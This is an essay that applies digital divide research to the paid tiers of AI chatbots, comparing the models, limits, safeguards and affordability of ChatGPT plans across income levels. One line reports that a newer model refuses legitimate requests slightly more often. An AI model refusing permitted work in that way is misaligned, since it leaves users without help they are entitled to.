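# Paid tiers of frontier AI and the digital divide: who gets which capabilities, safeguards and risks

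## Digital divide theory and what it predicts about AI

Companies that build AI chatbots usually offer the same product at several prices, including a free tier. Suppose two people ask the same chatbot the same question about taking two medicines together, but one has a free account and the other pays for a monthly subscription. Their screens look nearly identical, but the subscriber may be using a more capable model, with a higher limit on questions and different terms on how long the company keeps the conversation and who can read it. The two answers may also differ in how cautious they are. What subscribers get varies between companies and changes from month to month.

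Since the 1990s, sociologists and communication researchers have studied the *digital divide*, which means unequal access to, use of, or benefit from a digital technology across social groups or countries. They developed the idea for computers and the internet, and most of them assumed that a connection is good and a better connection is better. AI services complicate this assumption because they come with safeguards, which can help users, get in their way, or be used to monitor them. The question is whether a theory about who gets online can also describe who gets safeguards, whom companies monitor, and where the risk of misuse lies.

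### Tiers, safeguards and misuse

A *price tier* is a version of an AI service defined by what the user pays, from free accounts to enterprise contracts. Tiers can differ in many ways, including access to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company can reserve that model for paying customers, or open it to everyone and ration its use.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, whether to its user or to others. Safeguards sit at three layers:

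- *Model-level safeguards* are safe behaviour that the developer has trained into the model itself, such as refusing a request for help with a nerve agent.
- *System-level safeguards* run around the model. They are filters, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "weapons-related") and monitors, and they can block content or flag it for review.
- *Account-level safeguards* attach to the user: an estimate of the user's age, an identity check, a stricter setting, a ban.

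A company can treat customers differently at each layer. Two tiers that run on the same model share whatever caution the developer trained into it, but the company can still put a stricter filter around one of them. Tiers that run on different models may also differ in their trained behaviour, even if nobody intended that.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to harm others, such as through fraud, hacking or weapons work. It is distinct from harm to the user, such as when someone takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. Victims of misuse may never have used an AI product themselves, as with pensioners who receive convincing letters that a swindler wrote with a chatbot.

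"Exposure to safeguards" can therefore mean *protection*, *restriction* or *surveillance* of the user. A model protects a user when it detects signs of a crisis and points to a helpline. A filter restricts a chemistry teacher when it blocks an ordinary answer about explosives. A company surveils a user when it stores a conversation so that staff can check it for abuse. One mechanism often does several of these at once. If a company guesses from a person's writing that she is under 18 and switches her account to a stricter setting, she gets some protection from sexual content but loses some legitimate answers, and the company has profiled her to do it. Counting safeguards to see which tier has more would mix these together, and much of the disagreement about whether cheap AI is under-protected or over-policed probably comes from people counting different things.

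### From having a connection to using it well

Official concern with the digital divide grew out of telephone policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the share of households with a telephone as its yardstick until its report *Falling Through the Net* (1995). The agency had the Census Bureau add questions about computers and modems to a November 1994 survey of 54,000 households. Among households with incomes under $10,000, 4.5% had a computer in rural areas and 7.6% in central cities. The phrase "digital divide" appeared in the title of NTIA's follow-up, *Falling Through the Net II* (1998), a year before the publication that van Dijk's *Digital Divide* (2017) identifies as its first official appearance.

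These reports sorted people into haves and have-nots, which was a sensible way to begin when few people had the technology. But the 1995 figures showed that knowing who owned the equipment was not enough to tell who would do something useful with it. Among households with a computer and modem, several of the groups furthest behind in ownership were the keenest users of services that might improve their position. NTIA reported that just over half of rural Native American households that used online services took courses that way, a larger share than among white households.

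By late 2000, more than half of Americans were online. In *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) argued that researchers should turn to differences among people who already had access. They compared the internet with schooling. Once nearly every child attends high school, attendance explains little, so researchers study class sizes, college-preparatory tracks and which university a student gets into. They proposed five dimensions of inequality among internet users.

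*Technical apparatus* is the quality of the hardware, software and connection. People with slow machines could not open some sites, and DiMaggio and Hargittai expected them to go online less and learn less because their time online was less rewarding. *Skill* covers knowing how to search, how the web is organized and how to fix things that break. *Social support* is having someone to ask for help, such as help-desk staff or a cousin. *Purpose* is what people go online for, and DiMaggio and Hargittai distinguished uses that build skills, income or political influence from entertainment.

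*Autonomy of use* is the dimension most directly relevant to AI safeguards. DiMaggio and Hargittai asked whether people had access at home or had to travel to a library, whether they faced time limits and filters, and whether an employer monitored them and how strictly it enforced its rules. They expected higher-ranking employees to have more freedom and people with more freedom to benefit more. This scheme treats filters and monitoring only as disadvantages and does not consider that they might protect the user. That was fair for an adult looking for a job on a library computer in 2001, but it is less obviously fair for an AI service whose filter may prevent a user from getting a dangerous answer.

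They also pointed out that privacy had depended on money before. In the early and middle decades of the telephone, subscribers who shared a party line could not hold a confidential conversation on it, while others had a line of their own.

DiMaggio and Hargittai make another argument in the same paper that gets less attention than the five dimensions but may matter more for AI. They argue that individuals' resources alone cannot explain inequality, because companies and governments decide how much those resources count. Whether someone with a slow modem could use a website, for example, depended on whether its designers offered a text-only version. Price tiers are a very clear case of such a decision, because the company, rather than the user's income, determines which model free users get, and it can change that model at short notice.

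### Measuring skill by watching people search

A year later, Hargittai's *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002) tested the skill dimension directly. The title named the gaps in skills and kinds of use, as distinct from the first-level gap in having the technology. Hargittai defined skill as the ability to find information on the web efficiently and effectively. She measured it by sitting behind people and watching them use the web, rather than asking them to rate their own skill as most surveys do.

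Hargittai drew a random sample of internet users from the suburbs of a New Jersey county. In the summer and autumn of 2001, 54 people took part, a response rate of 64%. Each chose a familiar type of computer and browser and tried to find five things: local cultural events, music to listen to online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. She set no time limit and gave no hints. When people said they could not do a task, she encouraged them to keep trying and moved on only after they had said so several times.

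Half of the participants, 27 people, completed all five tasks, and another 17 completed four. Ten managed between one and three. The tasks varied a good deal in difficulty:

| Task | Completed it | Average time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Music to listen to | 94% | 1.6 minutes |
| Tax forms | 94% | 2.5 minutes |
| Local events | 87% | 2.2 minutes |
| Art by children | 85% | 2.1 minutes |
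| Comparison of candidates on abortion | 61% | 3.8 minutes |

People differed more in speed than in success. Among the 27 who found everything, the fastest took about two and a half minutes in total and the slowest about thirty, though any survey of access would have put them in the same category.

Age and experience accounted for part of the variation. People in their twenties completed an average of 4.7 tasks in about 8 minutes, while the three participants aged 70 or over completed 3.3 in about 24. Those who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks, against 4.5 for those with seven years or more. Men and women did equally well. The results for education were less clear than people who cite the study tend to suggest. Among participants who were no longer studying, those with graduate degrees did best, but those with only a college degree did worse than those with none.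 This is weak evidence, because the no-degree group had eight members and was younger. The sample was also wealthy and highly educated, with two-fifths holding graduate degrees, which would tend to hide an effect of education. According to a Princeton Alumni Weekly profile, Hargittai later found that first-year college students' web skills correlated with their parents' education, which is clearer evidence that social background matters.

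### Access as a sequence and as a loop

*The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon* (van Dijk and Hacker, 2003) distinguishes four successive kinds of access. People first need *mental access*, which means some interest in the technology and not too much fear of it. Next they need *material access*, a device and a connection. Then they need *skills access*, and finally *usage access*, meaning real opportunities to do something significant with those skills. As a society solves the mental and material problems, people fall behind in skills and usage instead.

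Dutch survey data from 1998 gave the sequence some support. Van Dijk and Hacker reported that household income was the strongest predictor of owning the equipment, but that it predicted skill and use less well or not at all. Age and gender were more important for those.

The Dutch gender gap may have been partly a gap in confidence. In van Dijk's later review of the field, tests that observed people performing tasks found no difference between men and women, although men had rated their own skills higher in questionnaires beforehand. The same review names education as the most important factor in skill, whereas the 1998 data had pointed to age and gender. Researchers who ask people to rate their own AI skills will also have trouble separating skill from confidence.

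Price tiers belong to the stage of material access, which van Dijk describes as a continuing process of getting new versions of hardware and software, including subscriptions. Users of paid AI tiers have to pay again every month, so income would continue to matter well past the stage at which it stopped mattering for Dutch computer owners.

Van Dijk then embedded access in a causal model, which he sets out in five statements. Inequalities between categories of people (young and old, managers and workers, rich and poor countries) produce an unequal distribution of resources, and by resources he means social contacts and skills as well as money. Unequal resources cause unequal access. Access also depends on the characteristics of the technology. Unequal access brings about unequal participation in society, in jobs, politics, friendships and public services. And unequal participation reinforces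 the categories and the distribution of resources from which the process began, so the model is a loop:

position → resources → access → participation → position

For example, a clerk with little spare money and no colleagues who use AI at work keeps the free version, gets less practice on harder tasks, and doesn't come to her employer's mind when a better job opens up. A worker who starts on a higher salary can pay for a better version, gets more practice, and is more likely to be considered for the better job, which would raise her salary further. A company's design of its tiers belongs to the theory's step about the characteristics of the technology, since a generous free version would weaken the link between the clerk's pay and her access.

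The evidence for the steps is uneven. Dozens of surveys support the link from resources to access. On the link from access to participation, van Dijk concedes that researchers had mostly studied correlations with demographics and neglected consequences. Testing the link from participation back to position would require following the same people for years, which neither Hargittai's sessions nor the Dutch surveys did.

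### Five countries, and a third level

Büchi, Just and Latzer (2016), in *Modeling the second-level digital divide*, asked how much social position still explains differences in internet use once most people are online. They used surveys from 2012 and 2013 in New Zealand, Sweden, the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where 78% to 92% of people aged 16 and over used the internet. They grouped online activities into social interaction, information seeking, entertainment and commercial transactions, and used age, gender, education, employment, student status and years of internet experience to predict how often people did each.

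Before comparing countries, the study checked whether the activities grouped together in the same way in each one. Otherwise, "entertainment" could mean different things in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Of the five countries, only New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States passed, so the study dropped the other two from the comparison. The check is tedious, and most comparative surveys skip it.

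The six predictors explained between 14% and 52% of the variation in use, depending on the country and the activity. Age was the strongest predictor. For social interaction and entertainment, its standardised coefficients in the three comparable countries ran from −0.55 to −0.67, so a person one standard deviation older scored more than half a standard deviation lower. Education was barely related to those two activities, but it predicted more information seeking (0.15 to 0.22) and more buying, booking and paying (0.18 to 0.30), which are closer to the uses that DiMaggio and Hargittai expected to benefit users.

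The most important limitation for AI tiers is that Büchi and colleagues left out income, because up to 40% of respondents had refused to state theirs. The study is good evidence that people with the same connection use it differently, but it provides no evidence about what happens when the difference between people is whether they pay a monthly fee.

Frequent use is still only a proxy for benefit, which matters most to the theory. The Dutch researcher Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper, of the London School of Economics, introduced the term "third-level divide" for gaps in what people gain from being online. The surveys behind this work asked, for instance, whether a person had found a job through the internet, bought something more cheaply, met a friend or learned which hospital was best for an illness. *Benefits and Harms from Internet Use* (Blank and Lutz, 2018) summarises van Deursen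 and Helsper's findings from the Netherlands. Younger people and those of higher social status benefited more, but not in every domain. Social benefits did not follow status, and unemployed people gained more than employed people.

### Do the gaps close?

Researchers disagree about whether digital divides close over time. On the *normalisation* view, early adopters pay high prices, prices fall, and eventually nearly everyone has the technology. On the *stratification* view, people who are ahead stay ahead, because they have moved on to something better by the time others adopt the technology. Van Dijk credits both theses to the political scientist Pippa Norris. Her 2001 book chapter, *Understanding the Digital Divide*, sorts the wider debate into optimists, pessimists and sceptics. The sceptics expect technology to adapt to the social order, not the reverse. *Digital Divide*, Coppock's (2003)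 review of the book, reports that Norris concluded internet use largely reflected existing inequalities.

The case for normalisation is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, and it rests partly on simple arithmetic. In DiMaggio and Hargittai's account, early users of a technology tend to be privileged in every respect at once, with a high income, a college degree, a white-collar job and a city address. Few people have all of these advantages, so as the number of users grows, the technology has to spread to people who have only some of them, such as a rural office worker or a graduate on low pay. Those people then show their relatives and neighbours how it works. Access gaps therefore narrow even without government action, as long as these advantages overlap only moderately.

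Van Dijk and Hacker object that the adoption curve assumes a fixed product. A computer with an internet connection in 2000 was a different product from one ten years earlier, and when broadband arrived, the old gaps by income and education reappeared in a milder form. They add that information is a *positional good*, meaning that part of its value lies in having it before other people do. They also criticize "free" access, which in their experience came with monthly fees, long contracts, poor service or the sale of the user's privacy.

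Büchi and colleagues interpret their results as mostly rejecting normalisation. That seems too strong, because they had only one snapshot per country, which cannot show whether a gap is closing. Age was the strongest predictor in their data, and van Dijk expects the age gap in usage to shrink as generations replace one another, while the education gap lasts. In *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, DiMaggio and Cohen argue more generally that nobody can tell whether a given level of inequality is a long-term problem without a model of how the technology spreads.

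For AI, both views could be right, but about different quantities. Suppose a company releases each new model to subscribers first and moves it to the free version some months later. The free version keeps improving but always stays months behind, so researchers would see normalisation if they measured what free users can do and stratification if they measured the lag. For help with a tax form, the level of capability matters. The lag matters when people are competing, as when two applicants want the same job or an attacker targets a network that someone else is defending.

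### More use, more harm

Nearly all the research described so far treats use as a good that some people have too little of. DiMaggio and Hargittai distinguished entertainment from more productive uses, but they still considered only the size of the benefit. Blank and Lutz objected that the field had ignored harm, apart from a separate literature on children, and they set out to measure benefits and harms in the same population.

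The data came from the 2013 Oxford Internet Survey, which was conducted face to face across Great Britain, and the analysis covered about 1,260 internet users. The three benefits were saving money, finding out about an event and finding information that improved one's health. The six harms were getting a virus, buying a product that was not as described, being asked for bank details, receiving spam, stumbling on pornography and having credit card details stolen. In the previous year, 57% of users had experienced none of the harms, while only 17% had experienced none of the benefits.

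Blank and Lutz found that older people, more educated people and heavier users suffered more harm from using the internet. The amount of use alone explained about 18% of the variation in harm, but more educated people suffered more even after the study allowed for how much they used the internet. Blank and Lutz suggest this is because educated people do more kinds of things online, including banking and shopping, where there is more to lose. Income had no direct effect. Digital divide theory, extended to harm, would predict the worst outcomes among poor, old and less educated users, and only the prediction about age held up.

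They also report a correlation of 0.82 between benefits and harms, and conclude that those who gain most also suffer most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation is between the values their two models predict. Both models use the same list of characteristics, and amount of use is the strongest predictor in each, so their predictions would be similar even if the benefits and harms people actually experienced were much less closely related.

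There are other reasons for caution. Counting incidents gives a stolen card the same weight whether or not the victim has savings. Educated users may also be better at noticing when something has gone wrong. Blank and Lutz also cite a 2013 Pew Research Center survey in the United States in which poorer users were more susceptible to bad experiences online. Despite these doubts, the modest claim that harm is not simply concentrated at the bottom of the social scale still holds.

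Surveys in both traditions measure benefits and harms to the user, but not harm the user does to other people. That omission was tolerable for search engines and faster modems, but many AI safeguards exist to protect people other than the user, so a restriction that disadvantages the user may benefit someone else.

### Predictions for AI

For the theory to hold for AI, a person's social position must affect which price tier they use, and the tier must affect which safeguards they get. Each link needs its own evidence, so a finding that free users get less of something does not show that poor people do. A hospital cleaner may have an enterprise account through work, and a wealthy pensioner may never have thought of paying. The cleaner's case also involves the autonomy dimension, since the employer who pays for the account may want to see how staff use it.

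If safeguards are a benefit, like a faster connection, van Dijk's loop implies that poorer users get fewer of them. Companies would sell safer behaviour along with capability, so the free model would give worse advice on medicines, miss more signs of distress and comply with more harmful requests. Researchers can test this by giving the free and paid models the same prompts and counting the failures. Hargittai's results suggest a further gap within each tier, because protective settings help only the people who find them.

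If safeguards are a burden, the autonomy dimension implies the reverse, that poorer users get more of them. Free users would face more refusals and stricter filters, the company would keep their conversations longer, and they would have fewer ways to opt out. Users with money or institutional standing would get looser rules, much as DiMaggio and Hargittai expected higher-ranking workers to be monitored less.

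If safeguards are a mixture of the two, there should be no single gradient from poor to rich. For instance, a company might protect its free and paying users equally well, restrict them equally, and keep far more data on the free ones. But almost any mixed set of findings could seem to confirm this prediction. A testable version requires that, as the price rises within one company's products, at least one of protection, restriction and surveillance stays the same while another changes, or that two of them move in opposite directions. If all three rise or fall together, the prediction is wrong.

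Blank and Lutz's results suggest that the people who use AI most, who may well be subscribers, will experience more harm themselves, regardless of safeguards. Digital divide theory doesn't address misuse, but a natural guess is that the danger increases with a model's capabilities and with how easily someone can use it unobserved. If the most capable models are in the expensive tiers, the most dangerous customers are those who can afford them, and their victims may not have accounts.

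## What paying for AI buys

Each of these predictions depends on what customers get for a higher price. Part of the price covers computing. One more visitor costs a website almost nothing, but a chatbot company has to run a very large calculation for every reply, on chips that could be serving someone else. Larger models and longer text make a reply more expensive.

### What a reply costs

The prices published by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, give a rough idea of this expense. Software developers who connect their programs to its models through an *application programming interface* (API) pay by the *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. A hundred tokens make about 75 English words. The GPT-6 family, introduced in September 2026, includes a small model, Luna, a mid-sized one, Sol, and a large one, Astra. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists Luna at $0.10 per million input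 tokens, and AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) lists Astra at $10 per million for input and $50 for output. The last two columns below assume a question of 1,000 tokens, including earlier conversation, and a reply of 500.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One short exchange | Ten a day for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
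| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00035 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.007 | $2.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.035 | $10.50 |

These prices include OpenAI's profit margin, which nobody outside the company knows, but the ratios between them are still informative. In mid-2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. If the other 850 million each had ten short exchanges a day, their use would cost about $1.1 billion a year at Luna's prices and about $21 billion at Sol's. Most people ask far less than that, but their use would still be about twenty times as expensive at Sol's prices, which explains much of why free users get Luna.

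Hard tasks cost much more than short exchanges. A *reasoning* model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and OpenAI bills developers for those steps as output. A task that takes 20,000 output tokens on Astra costs a dollar, so twenty such tasks would cost as much as a $20 subscription.

OpenAI's limits for business customers follow these costs closely. *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 5 to 45 messages per five-hour window with GPT-6 Astra for a standard seat, or 250 to 2,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, an older small model. Luna's allowance is 44 to 50 times as large, while Astra's API price was 50 times Luna's for input and about 42 times for output. These ratios are so close that OpenAI probably bases the allowances and the prices on the same estimate of computing cost.

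### Versions that save the seller nothing

Prices also depend on how much customers are willing to pay. In *Versioning* (1998), an article advising companies that sell information, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian argued that cost is a poor guide to what such companies should charge, because the first copy of a database or program is expensive to make and further copies cost almost nothing. Customers differ in how much they would pay, but they won't tell the seller. Shapiro and Varian therefore advised sellers to offer several versions and let customers choose. A professional trader pays for live share prices, while an amateur settles for the same prices twenty minutes late. The delay saves the seller nothing and is there only to stop the trader from buying the amateur's version.

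Sellers sometimes spend money to make the cheap version of a product worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes an IBM laser printer that printed five pages a minute, while a more expensive model printed ten. The two were the same machine, except that IBM had altered the slower one to make it pause. The paper also shows that this practice can leave every buyer better off, including those who get the slower printer, because the seller might otherwise have offered only the expensive model. So a restriction can be versioning without harming anyone.

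AI services fall between the two cases, since a reply costs more to provide than a copy of a database, but some differences between plans cost the company nothing. To identify the differences that do cost something, one can ask whether giving a feature to one more customer would raise the company's costs. If it would, one can also ask whether a customer on a cheaper plan can buy that feature alone by paying that cost.

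Computing costs don't explain why ad-free replies are a paid feature, because a reply without an advert takes no more computing than a reply with one. Adverts are another source of revenue for OpenAI, and it can charge users to remove them. Single sign-on, which lets staff use their company password, also costs very little per person, but OpenAI offers it only to business customers.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a $500 monthly plan with a faster service called Ultrafast, which must use more or better hardware. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could not unlock it by buying extra credits, so even those willing to pay for the computing had to move up a plan. Versioning explains this restriction well, although a shortage of fast chips would also be a reason to limit access.

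Longer text costs more to process, but that only partly explains the limits on ChatGPT's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. AI Toolbox found that developers could give GPT-5.6 Sol up to 1,050,000 tokens through the API, while Plus subscribers had a window of 256,000 tokens with the same model. OpenAI chose the smaller limit for the plan and could change it without building anything.

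### The ChatGPT ladder in late 2026

OpenAI sells four ChatGPT plans to individuals (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and two to organizations (Business and Enterprise). The prices and context windows below come mostly from AI Toolbox, which took them from OpenAI's pages on 9 September. The models listed are as of late November.

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Context window for quick replies | Context window for reasoning | Adverts |
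|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | 27,000 tokens | Varies | In some countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | 54,000 | 256,000 | In some countries |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 | 54,000 | 256,000 | None |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2, and GPT-6 Astra in a "Pro" mode | 128,000 | 400,000 | None |
| Business | $25 per user, or $20 if paid yearly | GPT-6.2, and some Astra | 54,000 | 256,000 | None |
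| Enterprise | Negotiated | GPT-6.2, and Astra where the employer allows it | 128,000 | 256,000 | None |

Go subscribers get more file uploads, more images and a longer memory than Free users, but the plan does not include Sol, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. Paying $8 for Go also does not remove adverts. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it would start showing adverts to Free and Go users in the United States and keep its more expensive plans free of them. It extended adverts to Australia, New Zealand and Canada from 16 April 2026, according to the Urdu edition of its *ChatGPT release notes*.

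Plus is the lowest tier with a better model and no adverts. It also includes Astra, but only in two separate tools: Work, an agent that carries out office tasks such as turning documents into a slide deck, and Codex, which writes software. Notebookcheck reported in September that Plus subscribers could not use Astra in the ordinary chat window because that required a Pro plan. Free users can also use Work and Codex, but with tight limits and a weaker model.

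Pro subscribers pay for more usage. In September, the $100 plan allowed five times as much as Plus and the $200 plan twenty times as much, so a heavy user on the $200 plan paid half as much per unit as a Plus subscriber. These multiples don't last. OpenAI changed its Pro allowances at the end of September. A month later, it doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans and reversed a cut on the $200 plan.

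Organizations pay mainly for control over the service. A Business seat has the same context windows as Plus but adds shared billing, administration and different terms on data. Enterprise customers, who have the most expensive kind of contract, can even get new models later than $20 subscribers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex on 17 November, Plus and Pro users could select it at once, but Enterprise and university workspaces had it switched off until an administrator turned it on, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

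The difference between the windows matters for shorter documents than the token counts suggest. OpenAI estimates that a free account can take in about 12 pages of text at a time, a Plus account about 40, and a Plus account in reasoning mode about 320. A tenant can give Plus a whole 30-page lease, but on Free she has to send it in parts, and the model may miss that a clause on page 4 cancels one on page 27. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that when a chat fills up, the user can start a new one, sometimes with an automatic summary of the old one, but that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. ChatGPT may also offer an upgrade that lets the user continue in the same chat.

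GPT-6.2 slightly widened the gap between free and paying users. On 23 November, OpenAI began adding a conversational version to ordinary chat for Plus and higher tiers, but it gave no date for Free and Go users, according to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026). Schock, who draws on OpenAI's own documentation, reports that the model makes things up much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported a factual error. Its error rate is about the same as GPT-6 Sol's on other factual questions and on hard medical, legal and financial ones. It also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often.

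### More replies from a smaller model

Free and paying ChatGPT users had the same default model from May 2026 until July, and have had different ones since. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April for paying customers only, then in May made its quick version, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default for everyone, as NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter sharper default model free for everyone* reported. Paying users could also choose a reasoning version.

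| From | Free and Go, in ordinary chat | Plus, in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant or Thinking |
| July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Late November | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 |

The largest change for free users came in August. Until then, OpenAI had limited how many messages they could send in five hours, and the limit could vary by country and demand. Go and Plus subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users, subject to checks for abuse, and a "Think" button that gives the model more time on a hard question. Limits on file uploads, images and other tools remained. The change removed most of the reason to pay for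 Go, since extra messages had been one of its main attractions.

In exchange, free users moved to Luna, the smallest model of the new family. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* that free users had lost the limited access they once had to OpenAI's best reasoning models. The Think button makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model it replaced, which The Decoder accepted while standing by its objection. Both are right, because OpenAI was comparing Luna with what free users had before, while The Decoder was comparing free users with subscribers.

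OpenAI tested its models internally on financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Replies with at least one error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old one, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, which subscribers get. So for every 100 faulty replies from the old free model, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32. The improvement for free users was much larger than the remaining gap between them and subscribers, though Luna still gave almost a fifth more faulty replies than Sol. This is one test of short factual answers, and small models usually do worse on long tasks, where an early mistake spoils everything after it.

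### Claude and Gemini

The other large companies charge similar prices but divide their models differently. In early 2026 Anthropic offered its assistant Claude free, at $20 a month, and at $100 or $200 a month for heavy use. Google offered Gemini free, at about $8 or $20 a month, and at $250 a month for its top plan. The $20 price has become a convention and is a poor measure of cost, because the three companies' models differ in size and running cost.

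Anthropic gave free users its mid-sized model and reserved its largest for paying users. Claude Opus 4.7 required a paid plan in May, when NDTV contrasted it with OpenAI's free default model. Anthropic has also said it will keep Claude free of advertising, so other revenue has to cover the cost of serving free users, and the company limits their messages more tightly. By contrast, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it let free users try its best model a few times a day before moving them to a smaller one.

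These ways of rationing suit different people. Google's approach is better for someone who asks one hard question a week, because that question gets the best model, while unlimited Luna is better for someone who chats all day about easy things. Digital divide research would class both simply as free users.

### Who pays and who could

Based on figures from Axios, about one in eighteen ChatGPT users pays. This share is approximate because Axios gives the numbers of subscribers and weekly users as minimums, some subscribers do not use the service every week, and it is unclear how Axios counts people whose employer pays. OpenAI reported a billion weekly users in August, so the share may since have risen or fallen.

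Most people who don't pay presumably have no wish to, but many could not. The United Nations' Broadband Commission provides a yardstick for this. It set the target that by 2025 entry-level broadband in developing countries should cost less than 2% of monthly national income per head. The same rule applied to an AI subscription gives the income at which it becomes affordable:

annual income needed = (monthly price × 12) ÷ 0.02

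Go, at $8 a month, is affordable on an income of at least $4,800 a year, and Plus, at $20 a month, on at least $12,000. The Pro plans require incomes of $60,000, $120,000 and $300,000. The next table applies these thresholds to three countries, using rounded World Bank figures for national income per head in 2024.

| Country | Income per head | 2% of it, per month | Go ($8) | Plus ($20) | Pro ($200) |
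|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $2,700 | $4.50 | 3.6% of income | 8.9% | 89% |
| Brazil | $10,000 | $16.70 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 24% |
| United States | $84,000 | $140 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The average Indian cannot afford any paid plan at the dollar price. The average Brazilian can afford Go but falls just short of affording Plus, the cheapest plan with the better model. The $200 plan fails the affordability test even in the United States.

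Companies can adjust for this, as OpenAI did when it launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month (roughly $4.50), the UN ceiling for an average Indian income. But Go now has the same model as the free tier, so the lower price did not make Sol affordable.

The ability to afford Plus varies widely within India. *Income and Wealth Inequality in India, 1922–2023* (Bharti, Chancel, Piketty and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the top tenth of Indians received about 58% of national income and the poorer half about 15%. Applying those shares to the World Bank's average gives roughly $15,600 a head for the top tenth and $800 for the poorer half. Plus would take 1.5% of income in the first group, which is below the UN line, and 30% in the second. Well over a hundred million Indians could therefore pay for Plus, even though it looks unaffordable for the country as a whole, and the divide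 inside India is wider than the one between the average Indian and the average Brazilian.

National income also includes company profits and government revenue that never reach a household, so the calculations above slightly overstate how affordable every plan is. A whole family can share a broadband connection, but OpenAI's terms forbid sharing an account. Four Plus accounts for a couple and their two teenagers would cost $80 a month, on top of the broadband bill.

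However, the UN designed its yardstick for an entry-level service, and the entry-level version of ChatGPT is free, so strictly read, it passes wherever people can get online. Income is also the wrong measure when the subscription is a business expense. A freelance programmer who bills $100 an hour recovers the cost of the $200 plan if it saves her two hours a month, whatever her country's average income. The expensive plans are probably meant for people like her, and the people who can most easily afford them are those who can earn money from the model's work.

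### Whether the gap will close

In 2026 OpenAI has brought new model families to free users quickly, but not every paid model in them. GPT-6 appeared on 3 September and reached Free accounts five weeks later, on 8 October, but free users got Luna, a smaller model in the family. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Sol became available to them in ordinary chat. Because a shared family name doesn't mean equal ability, the lag has to be measured by how long it takes for the free model to become as good as an earlier paid one.

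The rapid fall in prices for a given quality is good evidence that the lag is short. GPT-5.5, the best model available to Plus subscribers in the spring, cost developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By the autumn, GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10. Small models also became cheaper, from $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI priced its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, a fifth less than its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Astra also needs fewer tokens, so it reached new benchmark highs at less than a third of the earlier cost per task. When a model becomes that much cheaper to run, a company can afford to offer a similar one for free.

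Competition also limits how long a company can hold a capability back. *Open-weight models* are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the overall frontier by about three months on average. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models from less than a year earlier. If OpenAI let its free model fall too far behind, users could switch to a service that runs a better open-weight model. Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate open models' abilities if their developers train with those tests in mind, so the lag in everyday work could be longer.

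The argument that the gap persists starts with the rising price of the top plan. The most expensive individual ChatGPT plan cost $20 a month when OpenAI introduced Plus in February 2023. The top price rose to $200 in December 2024 and $500 in September 2026. It rose even though the price per token fell, because people found uses that consume far more tokens. Alongside the $500 plan, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. It offered them to Pro subscribers and holders of its premium business seats. Free users can now have unlimited text chat, which was the whole product in 2023 but is now its cheapest part.

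Van Dijk and Hacker object to the adoption curve because the product changes while people are still adopting it, and their objection fits AI closely. Even a short lag can leave a large gap when models are improving quickly, since three months of fast progress can matter more than a year of slow progress.

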